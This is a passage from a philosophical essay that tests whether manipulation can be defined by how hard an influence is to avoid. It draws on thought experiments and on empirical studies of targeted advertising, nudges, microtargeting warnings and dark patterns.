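It is hard to count the people who wanted to refuse when the influence changes what they want. Wertheimer describes a man with diabetes who ignores all advice to exercise until someone tells him that the disease may cause impotence. He then wants to exercise. He had nothing to resist if we go by what he wants afterwards, but if we go by what he wanted before, he seems to have failed to resist, even though he only learned something that mattered to him. Saghai's revised definition handles the case better because it depends on whether the influence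 weakened the man's capacities to oppose the pressure or made them harder to use, and a true statement about diabetes would not ordinarily do either.

However, Wertheimer seems too quick to treat frequent resistance as proof that an influence is non-controlling. Suppose a man nags ten friends to join his gym, and eight hold out only by enduring weeks of unpleasant conversations. This shows that the nagging can be resisted, but not that it is easy to resist. The other two may have found it too hard to resist.

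He also rejects the idea that influences lie on one scale from less to more controlling. In his view, whether an influence is compatible with freedom depends on how it works, not on how much it controls someone. An offer may move someone more effectively than a threat and still leave her freer. He thinks the claim that threats always control people more than offers do is true only by definition, if we call a threat coercive only when it succeeds.

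Saghai had adopted a definition of this kind. Grant objected that a lie may control someone more than a threat of force that she does not believe. Saghai replied in a footnote that all the categories in his scheme are success terms, and that Grant had confused successful coercion with attempted coercion. The reply protects his ranking, but it also means we cannot infer from coercion's place at the top how well threats usually work.

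Saghai's classifications don't depend on strength of effect alone. He discusses a programme in Malawi that paid residents 10 percent of a day's wage for collecting the results of their HIV tests. He suspects that such a small payment works mainly because people overvalue immediate rewards. He says that whether to call it a nudge, an incentive or a behavioural prod depends on how misleading that overvaluation is, so the number of residents who collected their results is not enough to classify it.

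The Montana drinking campaign is a harder case for Saghai. Wertheimer points out that students seem to drink less because they want to conform, whether the figure they hear is true or false. If so, a truthful and a misleading poster that gave the same figure would reduce drinking by the same amount. Saghai holds that only the misleading poster would be hard to resist, because students trust its source. But they would trust the source of the truthful poster just as much. The posters obviously differ morally, but it is not clear that this difference lies in how easily students can resist them.

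### How much targeted advertising changes what people buy

Concern about online manipulation has often focused on advertisements tailored to viewers' personalities. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested such advertisements in three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected users by their "likes". In a database of personality questionnaires, for example, people who liked the science-fiction title "Stargate" tended to be introverted.

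In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer showed women advertisements written for extraverts or for introverts. The advertisement matched the woman's presumed personality in half the combinations. The second experiment used the same design to advertise a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. In the third, a games company advertised a puzzle game to an audience the researchers had found to be introverted, using either its standard text or a calmer one that began "Phew! Hard day?"

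| Product advertised | Comparison | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Matched against mismatched | 15 against 10 |
| Crossword app | Matched against mismatched | 661 against 507 |
| Puzzle game | Tailored against standard | 374 against 324 |

The beauty campaign had the largest relative effect and the smallest absolute one. Women who saw a matched advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but this amounted to about five extra purchases for every 100,000 women reached. In the crossword campaign, matching helped among people low in openness but made no significant difference among people high in openness.

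Susser and Grimaldi summarize the study by saying that targeted advertisements were nearly 50 percent more effective than generic ones, although fewer than 1 percent of viewers bought anything. The first part is misleading because the figure of about 50 percent comes from comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones. An advertisement written for the opposite temperament may put a woman off, which would make the matched one look more effective than it is. Only the puzzle game experiment compared tailored text with an ordinary advertisement, and the tailored text produced about 15 percent more installs. "Fewer than 1 percent" is accurate, but the purchase rate in the beauty campaign was far below 1 percent, at about one woman in 8,000.

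The tailoring may not have caused even these differences. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, argue that the experiments did not adequately control for factors that could affect both who saw which advertisement and who bought something. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe this problem more generally. When an advertiser tests two advertisements on a platform, the platform's algorithm shows each to the mix of users it predicts will suit that advertisement, so the advertiser cannot tell whether the text or the audience caused a difference in results. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, also warn that such tests do not assign advertisements to consumers at random.

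Each beauty advertisement sold more to its intended audience, so better writing in one advertisement cannot alone explain the result. But the algorithm could still have shown each advertisement to different women within the same audience, so the figures are uncertain even as measures of strength.

The purchase rates are even poorer evidence of how hard the advertisements were to resist. More than 99.9 percent of the women who saw a matched advertisement bought nothing, but they didn't all resist it. Many probably scrolled past without reading it, and others may have had no use for the product. The extra buyers gained by matching may have been glad to find something they liked, or unusually vulnerable to that kind of appeal. Matz and colleagues worry that a casino could aim advertisements at people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. Such a campaign might have a tiny average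 effect and still reach a few people who find it extremely hard to refuse.

Most research on targeted advertising does not measure purchases. Susser and Grimaldi found that platforms guard their data, so researchers often count clicks, ask people whether they intend to buy or how much they would pay, or track how long they look at an advertisement. The results range from little evidence of an effect to significant effects, and in some studies the targeting backfired because people found it intrusive. An influence can also be strong by one measure and weak by another. In a study by Krotzek, tailored political appeals made people feel better about a candidate but no more likely to say they would vote for that candidate.

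### How much nudges change behaviour

Estimates of the average effect of nudges differ greatly. Mertens and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), combined more than 200 published studies and found an average effect of just over 0.4 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people making a given choice from 50% to roughly 70%.

Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal that studies are more likely to be published when the nudge works. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, or about two points for the same choice, and could not rule out an average of zero. They also found that effects varied a good deal, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one hardly works.

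In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos analyzed the records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, including unpublished trials. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

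Schramme cites two publications from 2016 as evidence that nudges towards healthier eating have no significant effect on measures such as calorie intake. He adds that even a real improvement in a population's health would not show what a nudge had done for any individual in it.

The weak effects of these nudges do not show that they are easy to resist. A letter reminding people to pay their taxes may have a small effect because most of them were going to pay anyway, or because they never open the envelope, and neither fact concerns their ability to resist it. Likewise, a default's 40-point effect does not show that people were unable to resist it.

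If average results show that 48 percent of the people who read a message refused to do what it urged, those people were able to resist it in those circumstances. Their refusal does not show that resisting was easy, or that the people who complied could have resisted.

### Testing resistibility directly

To find out whether people can resist an influence, researchers could make them aware of it, give them a reason to resist, and see whether they do. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tried the first step, with 666, 432 and 669 participants. The experiments used real political advertisements from Facebook and participants selected for being high or low in openness. Each participant rated five advertisements that did not match their personality and ten that did. A pop-up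 warning, which participants had to close, covered five of the matching ones.

Participants found the matching advertisements more persuasive, and the warning made little difference. In the first experiment, the average rating on a five-point scale was 2.47 for mismatched advertisements, 2.68 for matching ones and 2.66 for matching ones with a warning. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the third experiment, and Carrella and colleagues concluded that its effect was small enough to treat as zero in all three.

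That conclusion depends on a lenient standard, which counted any change of up to about 0.13 points as negligible. The whole advantage of matching was only 0.15 to 0.22 points, so a warning could have removed more than half of it and still have counted as useless. In the third experiment, the estimated effect of the warning was 0.06 points, over a third of the 0.17-point advantage.

The experiments also gave participants no reason to resist. Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement seemed, including whether they liked it and would click on it, but a person can find an advertisement appealing and still ignore it easily. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them, much as employees might take the disclosure of a pension default as advice. The researchers found that a warning alone does little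 to reduce the appeal of a tailored message, which is a weaker result than finding that people cannot resist one.

Researchers could supply the missing reason by paying people to refuse. Suppose they send the message from the earlier example to half of a large group, and promise some people in each half a small sum if they refuse. Among people not offered payment, 50 percent accept without the message and 52 percent accept with it. If payment lowers both figures to 20 percent, the message no longer has an effect, which suggests that people can resist it when they have a modest reason to. If the figures are instead 20 and 22 percent, the message still leads some people to give up the money, and it begins to look hard to resist. By varying the payment, the researchers could estimate how strong a reason people need. They could also repeat the test with people who are tired or in a hurry, since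 on Saghai's account these circumstances can make it hard to resist an influence that would otherwise be easy to resist.

The drawback of payment is that it puts people on their guard. Someone who resists an advertisement because a researcher has offered her five pounds to do so might not resist it at home. Comparing people who receive both a payment and a warning with people who receive only one would help to separate the effect of motivation from that of awareness, but no experiment can make people want to resist an influence without changing anything else about their situation.

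Repeated trials could reveal whether an average effect comes from a few people or from everyone. Suppose each of the 10,000 people faces the choice 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. If the message overpowers 200 people who would otherwise refuse, those 200 will accept every time they see it and never when they don't. If it raises everyone's chance of accepting from 50 to 52 percent, each person will accept an average of 10.4 times with the message and 10 times without it, and nobody will stand out. In practice, people who see the same message 20 times may learn to ignore it or give in from weariness. Someone who accepts every time may also have wanted to, so researchers would still have to give her a reason to refuse and see whether she does.

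## Defining manipulation by avoidability, and the problem of irresistible arguments

If researchers paid people to refuse an influence and most of them gave in anyway, we would have good evidence that the influence is hard to resist. Whether it also manipulates them depends on whether some version of the avoidability criterion is true. Philosophers have often linked manipulation to influences that are hard to resist, but most have claimed less than the full criterion.

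### Versions of the criterion

The connection comes from picturing influences on a spectrum, with rational persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation in between. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), written with Nancy King, Faden and Beauchamp describe a case in the middle. A doctor makes it clear she will be upset if her patient does not take a drug. He is not convinced he should take it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to get on better with her. He does not find refusing overwhelmingly difficult, but he does find her "awkward and difficult to resist". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count such in-between cases as manipulation.

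Their definition of manipulation does not mention how hard the influence is to resist. *Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare*, which places manipulation between coercion and persuasion, quotes them as calling it a "catch-all category". It covers any intentional and successful influence that changes a person's options without coercion, or changes her perception of them without persuasion. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this definition includes far too much. Under it, a professor who offers students extra credit for attending a lecture and a man who cheers up his partner with a compliment after a tough day would both be manipulating people.

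Students can easily skip the lecture, so Faden and Beauchamp's definition allows for manipulation that is easy to resist. They say themselves that some manipulative influences are controlling and others are compatible with autonomous action, depending on how hard the target finds them to resist and how much they interfere with her understanding. They use resistibility to decide when manipulation spoils consent and to define coercion, as influence by irresistible threats. The part of their book headed "A Subjective Criterion of Resistibility" belongs to their discussion of coercion.

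Joel Feinberg arranged ways of getting people to act on a "spectrum of force" that runs from compulsion through coercion to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and finally simple requests. He put the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act "somewhere in the manipulation or persuasion part of the scale". This leaves open how much manipulation forces people to act, and even whether some persuasion does. Manipulation's place on the scale also doesn't define it, because other kinds of influence could fall between coercion and persuasion.

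Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote in 1992 that an attempt to influence someone becomes manipulative when the influencer stops mainly trying to convince her in good faith and deliberately puts pressure on what he takes to be the manipulable features of her motivation. Coercion, by contrast, involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. Kligman and Culver therefore distinguish manipulation from coercion by its resistibility and from persuasion by the influencer's aim. They did not offer this as a strict definition, and Jongepier and Klenk report that they considered the search for one a "fruitless endeavour".

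Joel Rudinow came closest to the avoidability criterion. In 1978 he began by proposing that someone attempts to manipulate another person if and only if he tries to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

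Rudinow therefore held something like the "only if" version for pressure. But the word "supposed" makes this a condition on what the influencer believes. If Irving thinks that Tonya cannot bear to be called selfish, and calls her selfish, he has attempted to manipulate her even if she laughs at him. Deception need not exploit such a weakness, so the definition as a whole does not require manipulation to be hard to avoid. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead interprets Rudinow as describing people who manoeuvre others into situations with very limited options.

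Sapir Handelman treats control as a separate dimension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests classifying influences by how much pressure they exert, how close they come to outright lying and how much they control the target. Two influences could therefore be equally controlling but differ in the other respects. Jongepier and Klenk also list him among the theorists who think manipulation must be hidden, which is a different requirement.

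The spectrum is a problem even for the claim that an influence is manipulative to the degree that it is hard to avoid. Allen Wood, quoted by Jongepier and Klenk, says that manipulation "influences choice without quite removing it", and Marcia Baron thinks that it can become so strong that it is indistinguishable from coercion. If they are right, an influence does not keep getting more manipulative as it gets harder to avoid, because at some point it turns into coercion.

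Most of these authors therefore think that resistance matters, but none defines manipulation in general as influence that is hard to avoid. Anyone who wants to define it that way has to argue for the definition.

### The control argument

A robber who says "Your money or your life!" does not get valid consent to take the money. In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) attributes this to her taking control of a decision that belongs to her victim. If she threatened only to mock him, we would expect him to keep his wallet, and it would be strange for him to claim that she had forced him to hand it over. Millum adds that control is a matter of degree. *The concept of voluntary consent* gives control a similar role, defining a voluntary action as one that is intentional and substantially free from controlling influences.

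Millum was writing about threats. One can extend his explanation to manipulation as follows:

1. To manipulate someone is to take control of a choice that is hers to make.
2. An influence that its target can easily avoid does not take control of her choice.
3. So an influence that its target can easily avoid does not manipulate her.

The conclusion is the "only if" version of the criterion. It is appealing partly because it would explain what is bad about manipulation, since people have a right to make their own choices. But Faden and Beauchamp would reject the first premise, because they think some manipulation does not control anyone.

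Whether the second premise is true depends on what "control" means. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent always grabs an undefended pawn, so she leaves one out as bait. He could easily leave it alone, yet in one reasonable sense she controls his next move. If control means reliably getting someone to do what one wants, an influence can be both controlling and easy to avoid. If control instead means leaving the target no easy way out, the second premise is true by definition, but the first premise becomes the claim that manipulation has to be hard to avoid, which the argument was supposed to prove.

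An argument from control to the "if" version would instead have to show that an influence that is hard to avoid takes control of the target's choice, and that taking control of her choice is enough to manipulate her. Kiener gives a reason to doubt the first claim. In his story about Betty, a cancer patient, her doctor sends a nurse she regards as almost infallible. In one version, the nurse only gets Betty to take the medical evidence seriously. Betty could not have resisted this influence, but she then realizes how stubborn she has been, thinks about the evidence for herself and agrees to surgery because of it. Kiener concludes that the nurse did not unduly control her decision about surgery. One could still say that the doctor manipulated her into listening.

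### The complaint argument

Another argument for the "only if" version appeals to what the target can fairly complain about:

1. If someone has manipulated a person, she has a complaint against him.
2. A person who could easily have avoided an influence has no complaint about it.
3. So if a person could easily have avoided an influence, nobody has manipulated her by means of it.

Greenspan supports the first premise for many cases, writing that the person manipulated has a complaint from his own standpoint. But she observes that we often endorse an element of manipulation in families and couples, and she mentions cheering up a friend, who might have nothing to complain about. A captured terrorist whose interrogator manipulates her by playing on her guilt to find a bomb may not have much of a complaint either. The premise holds only if manipulation always wrongs its target, which most philosophers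 deny.

Todd comes close to the second premise when he writes that someone swayed by her date's cologne cannot complain of manipulation, since she should have taken precautions. This seems wrong as a general principle. A man who leaves his bicycle unlocked could easily have prevented its theft, but he still has a complaint against the thief.

The date seems to be different because both people have accepted the rules. Once they are sitting at a small table, she can hardly avoid smelling his cologne, but she has no complaint. Suppose he also lies to her that his mother is dying. She could easily have avoided the deception by asking a mutual friend, but she does have a complaint, because the rules of dating do not allow that kind of lie.

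### Proofs, cries for help and threats

Even if the control and complaint arguments succeeded, they would show only that manipulation must be hard to avoid, not that every influence that is hard to avoid is manipulative. Irresistible arguments are an obvious problem for the second claim.

Suppose a teacher shows a student Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of the listed primes divides it. But every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, so the list must be missing at least one prime. Since this is true of any finite list, no such list contains all the primes.

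A student who follows these steps cannot help believing the conclusion, and she cannot easily stop believing it afterwards. If the lesson is compulsory, she could not have stayed away either. The influence is then about as hard to avoid as an influence can be, but the teacher has not manipulated her.

Unlike the bakery's free loaf, the proof is hard to resist even for someone with a good reason to resist it. If someone offered the student a thousand pounds to stop believing its conclusion, she might say she had changed her mind, but she would still believe it.

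Overwhelming evidence for an action is less of a problem for the criterion. Suppose an engineer shows the manager of a bridge photographs of a badly cracked cable, and the manager closes the bridge. She cannot help believing that it is unsafe, but she could still keep it open for another minute if an ambulance had to cross. The photographs give her a decisive reason to close it, but she is still able to act otherwise. A defender of the criterion could therefore apply it only to influences on action. That would be a large concession, because much manipulation works by changing beliefs, as Iago's manipulation of Othello does.

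Another response to the problem is to say that good arguments are always easy to resist. The article on couples' decisions describes persuasion as a "non-controlling (resistible)" form of influence, as if the two words meant the same. In its example, a man persuades his partner to have breast reconstruction because he knows how much her appearance means to her. She could presumably have refused, but the student could not have refused to believe the proof. It seems better to say that the proof is irresistible but does not control the student in any objectionable way. Saghai's revised account of easy resistance would classify the proof as easy to resist because it does not weaken the student's capacities. But that classification depends on how the proof affects her thinking, not on whether she could have avoided the belief.

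Some influences that do not work through argument are also irresistible. Suppose a swimmer hears a child in the water screaming for help and dives in before she has had time to think. She could not have ignored the scream, and the child meant her to dive in, but he has not manipulated her. If the child were in no danger and screamed only to get her attention, he would have manipulated her, even though the scream would be just as hard to ignore. How easily she could have resisted therefore cannot explain why only the second case is manipulation.

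Threats are a more familiar counterexample. Todd says a coercer tries to give his target considerations she will find irresistibly compelling. A gunman usually succeeds, and people call what he does coercion, not manipulation.

In a less violent example from Millum, Flora is tired of her boyfriend Ivan lying around the apartment and contributing nothing, so she tells him to pay rent or they will break up. He gets a job and pays. Millum thinks the threat may well control Ivan, since losing Flora might be much worse for him than a broken nose, but that it does not invalidate the payment because it is legitimate. It also seems odd to call the threat manipulation. If Flora had threatened to leave Ivan unless he stopped seeing his sister, many people would call that emotional blackmail, even if he found both threats equally hard to resist.

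### Counting only non-rational influences

A natural reply is to amend the criterion so that an influence is manipulative if it is hard to avoid and is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The proof, the photographs and the gunman are then no longer counterexamples.

Under the amended definition, however, something other than avoidability separates manipulation from persuasion. Suppose a subliminal image could make the student believe the same theorem. She cannot resist the image or the proof, but only the image manipulates her, because only the proof gives her a reason to believe the theorem. At most, avoidability could separate manipulative non-rational influences from harmless ones.

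The definition seems to count some harmless influences as manipulative. An interviewer cannot help seeing a candidate's good suit, and she may be unable to stop it from improving her opinion of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions moral appeals to the Golden Rule, which invite someone to imagine being on the receiving end of what he is about to do. A listener with a vivid imagination may be unable to stop himself from feeling for the other person. If these influences are non-rational, they are hard to avoid but harmless. If we widen "rational" to include appeals to emotion, we need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

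Lies are a more disputed test case. In an example Todd adapts from Rudinow, a man at a fork in the road gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk, so he sends people there when they ask the way to Pinsk. They have no reason to doubt him, which makes the lie hard to resist, and few people would call a lie rational persuasion. But Rudinow argued that this is not manipulation, because the man exploits a goal the travellers already have instead of giving them a new one.

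Todd doubts that explanation. Suppose the man tells the travellers that an accident has closed the road to Pinsk, so they decide to go to Minsk instead. He has now changed their goal, but Todd thinks that when they discover the truth they will feel duped and probably not manipulated. Todd suspects that the trick is not sophisticated enough, since it depends only on people's general tendency to trust what they are told. Philosophers who treat deception as a form of manipulation will disagree about both lies. But anyone who shares Todd's intuition has to accept that a non-rational influence can be hard to avoid without being manipulative.

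The amendment may also exclude too much. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Moti Gorin's example of a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting it. They think she seems to manipulate her voters, because she uses them purely as instruments. A sincere candidate could have given the same speech, and the voters would have found it equally hard to resist. If only the insincere politician manipulates them, the amended criterion fails to count her as manipulative, because her arguments are rational.

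Rudinow's idea of a weakness better explains why the proof is not manipulative. The student cannot resist the proof because she is good at following arguments, which is not a weakness, whereas someone who gives in to a guilt trip may do so because he cannot bear anyone's disapproval. But then the reason a target cannot resist matters more than the fact that she cannot.

Blumenthal-Barby makes a related objection to using resistibility as a test of autonomy. When someone conceals an option or uses subconscious cues, she argues, the concern is that the target was unaware of the influence, not that it was too strong to resist. A defender can answer that people cannot easily avoid what they cannot notice, so a broad enough notion of avoidability covers these cases. That seems correct, but the concealment explains both why the influence was hard to avoid and what is objectionable about it. It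 is unclear what the appeal to avoidability adds.

### What would have happened and what did happen

Most of the examples so far change how an influence works while keeping it equally hard to avoid. One can also use a method from the debate about free will to change only how hard an influence is to avoid, and not how it works.

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. He imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do something, and is ready to make him do it if Jones looks likely to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt considered him responsible because Black played no part in what he did.

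Suppose Irving gives Tonya an honest, sound argument for taking a job. He has also secretly fitted her with a device that would cloud her thinking if she started to look for a flaw in the argument. She is convinced straight away and takes the job, so the device stays off. She could not easily have resisted, because any attempt would have set off the device. But she took the job because of a good argument that she understood. Irving wronged her by fitting the device, and he was ready to do worse, but he persuaded her to take the job rather than manipulating her into it.

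Now suppose that there is no device and that Irving uses a guilt trip. Tonya's sister is sitting next to her and would have talked her out of feeling guilty if Tonya had expressed any doubt. Tonya says nothing, feels guilty and gives in. She could have escaped the guilt trip very easily, but this made no difference to how it worked on her. If Irving would have manipulated her without her sister there, it is hard to see why her sister's presence would change that.

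The general objection is this:

1. Whether an influencer manipulates someone depends on what he does and on how his influence actually moves her.
2. How easily she could have avoided the influence can change while all of that stays the same.
3. So how easily she could have avoided it does not determine whether he manipulates her.

If the objection succeeds, it counts against both the "if" and the "only if" versions. Jongepier and Klenk offer some support for its first premise by arguing that no end state, such as harm to the target, could fully characterize manipulation, because people can reach the same state in many ways, not all of them manipulative. The same reasoning applies to being unable to escape an influence, which can result from a proof, a threat at gunpoint or a guilt trip.

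But the first premise is controversial. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Whether people could easily have become aware of an influence depends on what would have happened if they had tried to find out, so a defender of the avoidability criterion can point out that other theorists also think such possibilities matter.

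Philosophers also dispute Frankfurt's original case, partly because it is unclear how Black could know in advance what Jones would decide unless something had already settled Jones's decision. This difficulty matters less for the story about Tonya because the avoidability criterion covers influences that are hard to avoid as well as those that are impossible to avoid. A device that worked nine times out of ten would still have made the argument hard to resist.

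Perhaps the best reply is that neither the device nor the sister is part of Irving's influence, so we should ask how easily Tonya could have resisted if neither had been there. This gives the right answer in both stories, but it does not help with Euclid's proof, which is irresistible without any device.

To deal with the proof as well, a defender could ask whether the process that actually moved the target would have had a different result if her reasons had been different. If the proof had contained a mistake, a careful student would probably have noticed and withheld belief. The guilt trip might have worked on Tonya even if she had done nothing to feel guilty about. This test seems to separate these cases, but it measures how well an influence responds to reasons, and an influence could pass it and still be impossible to avoid.

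### Framing that nobody can avoid

On the "if" version of the avoidability criterion, an influence would be manipulative because a patient could not avoid it. Some defenders of nudges draw almost the opposite conclusion from unavoidability when they excuse the surgeon because she has to mention one figure first, but they are referring to what the surgeon cannot avoid rather than what her patient cannot avoid.

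Douglas (2022), in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out a general argument of this type:

1. All the influences that a certain intervention has on people's choices are of a kind that would have been present without it.
2. An intervention does not wrong people if it influences their choices only in ways of a kind that would have applied to those choices anyway.
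3. So the intervention does not wrong them.

Douglas asks whether nudges wrong people. To show that nudges do not manipulate people, one would have to replace "wrong" with "manipulate" in the argument's second premise and conclusion.

Noggle's case of the man who bumps his rival out of a crowded subway car counts against this reasoning. A defender of nudges might say that this bump differs in kind from the inevitable ones because it was intentional and sent the rival in a direction he would not otherwise have gone. But Douglas points out that nudges usually have both of these features too. They replace accidental influences with intentional ones, and they steer at least some people towards different choices, since otherwise they would be pointless.

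Some critics think intention matters a great deal. Douglas quotes Till Grüne-Yanoff, who considers nudge policies manipulative partly because governments intend them to affect people's choices. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch hold that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one person's will on another, even if accidental influences would have distorted the choice just as much.

Anyone who uses the substitution argument has to deny that intention and direction always matter, and Douglas thinks this leads to an uncomfortable result. He imagines cafeteria staff spraying the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Many philosophers would say this wrongs the customers. But chemicals already influence what people want. Thirst, for instance, depends partly on the hormone angiotensin II, which the salt in food affects indirectly. So the spray could also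 count as replacing some chemical influences with others.

One might reply that the spray would be stronger than the influences it replaces, or would feel different. Douglas concludes that this reply does not rule out every version of the spray that seems wrong. In his original example, the drug produces only a mild desire, so the strength of its effect is probably not what troubles people.

The subway case is a limited analogy because the man uses physical force and harms his rival for his own benefit, whereas a surgeon may be trying to help. If the man had deliberately bumped a stranger out of the way of a falling suitcase, nobody would object. So the case shows only that an influence is not innocent just because some influence was inevitable, not that every deliberate choice of wording is manipulative.

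Suppose one surgeon gives the survival rate first because she has found that patients understand it better, and another does so because her clinic earns more when patients agree to surgery. Each has to say something first, and the patient would find the wording equally hard to resist in both cases. Many people would say that only the second surgeon manipulates the patient.

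## Weak influences that still seem manipulative

Euclid's proof does not count against the "only if" version of the avoidability criterion, which claims that every manipulative influence is hard to avoid. The usual objection to that version is short:

1. Some influences are manipulative.
2. Some of these influences are easy for their targets to resist.
3. So an influence does not have to be hard to resist in order to be manipulative.

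Almost everyone agrees that some influences are manipulative, so the argument depends on whether any of those are easy to resist. If some are, the objection also applies to avoidability in the wider sense. In that sense, a target can easily avoid an influence if she can easily resist it once she meets it, even if she could not have stayed away from it.

An influence can be easy to resist and still work often, as the railway company's insurance box showed. Some of the influences below have small effects and some do not, but the objection depends on how little it would take to refuse them.

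### Tricks that are easy to refuse

Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money. Over a weekend together he keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill uses the case to show that manipulation need not be hidden, since Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and how.

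Barnhill does not discuss how hard it would have been for Janice to go anyway, and a whole weekend of this might wear anyone down. So suppose that Mike tries it only once and does it badly. He has said much the same about every trip she has taken. Janice recognizes the speech, and on most days she would roll her eyes at it. This time she lets herself feel guilty, and she cancels the trip because of that.

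In another of Barnhill's cases, a patient stubbornly refuses his heart medicine until a nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though it is for his own good. The patient was evidently able to refuse, since he had already been doing so, and refusing again after the nurse's remark would have taken little effort.

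Mild flattery can work the same way. A man who wants to get out of writing a report tells a colleague that her reports are always much clearer than his. She has heard him say this to other people and could easily refuse, but she feels pleased and writes the report.

A false countdown timer is a more complicated case. Suppose a hotel website counts down the last ten minutes of an offer, but the clock restarts whenever anyone reloads the page. A customer who has seen it restart knows that it means nothing, though she may still hurry as the seconds run out. A customer who believes the clock can close the page whenever she likes, but she can't easily tell that she would lose nothing by waiting, and Saghai would probably say that the deception makes the influence hard to resist. The timer therefore supports the objection only when it influences someone who knows the deadline is false.

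The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a teenager's nagging for a new phone as an example of manipulation with an obvious purpose. The parent has the money and the authority. A parent who gives in on the twentieth evening may have found it hard to keep refusing, like the customer whose friend nags her to join his gym, but one who gives in on the second evening probably did not find it hard.

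Philosophers who explain manipulation as a kind of pressure seem committed to counting cases like these as manipulative. According to the encyclopedia's interpretation, most of them claim that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative. That claim limits how strong the pressure can be but sets no minimum.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Some influences on websites take little effort to refuse. "Dark patterns" are interface designs that confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments on how well such designs work.

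In the first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults filled in a questionnaire about privacy. The researchers then claimed to have signed them up for a data protection and identity theft plan that would be free at first and later cost a monthly fee. People in the control group could simply accept or decline. The researchers told participants only at the end that they had deceived them about the offer.

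The mild design put two small obstacles in the way of declining. The first screen offered a choice between "Accept and continue (recommended)", which the page had already selected, and "Other options". People who chose the other options then had to decline by picking a sentence which stated that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and the survey asked them why. The aggressive design added screens of information about identity theft, which people could not leave for at least ten seconds each, and a confusingly worded last question. Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in a presentation to California's privacy regulator:

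| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who quit the survey count as declining |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The mild design more than doubled the acceptance rate, and the aggressive one nearly quadrupled it. The gap between 42 and 37 percent implies that about one in eight people who saw the aggressive design abandoned the survey. Hardly anyone who saw the mild design did, and Luguri and Strahilevitz found that only the aggressive design provoked a backlash.

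The mild design matters more for the argument because declining took so little effort. A person could decline the plan by clicking past a recommendation, reading a slightly insulting sentence and giving a reason, with no penalty or enforced wait. Even so, acceptance was 15 percentage points higher than in the control group. If the design manipulated even one of the extra people who accepted, and that person could easily have declined, then manipulation does not have to be hard to resist.

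Both of those conditions need support. Calling a design a "dark pattern" does not establish the first, because the term also covers designs that merely confuse people or get in their way. An acceptance rate cannot establish the second, for the same reason that sales figures could not show how many railway customers had overlooked the insurance box.

In a field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), people installed a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie banners they saw as they used the internet. Hiding the consent options behind one extra click was the most effective of the dark patterns, even though resisting it took very little effort. Designs that changed only the banner's appearance had smaller effects. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner contained no dark pattern, so many of them may not have cared enough about cookies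 to make an extra click. If someone does not mind being tracked, accepting cookies is not a failure to resist. A plan with a monthly fee is a better test, since more people have a reason to refuse it.

Some tricks barely work. Luguri and Strahilevitz found in their experiments that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act at once did not make them more likely to accept. A false countdown timer resembles those messages, so it may be a weak influence in both senses, easy to ignore and usually ignored. Even if its average effect is about zero, a few customers may still hurry because of the clock.

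### Attempted and successful manipulation

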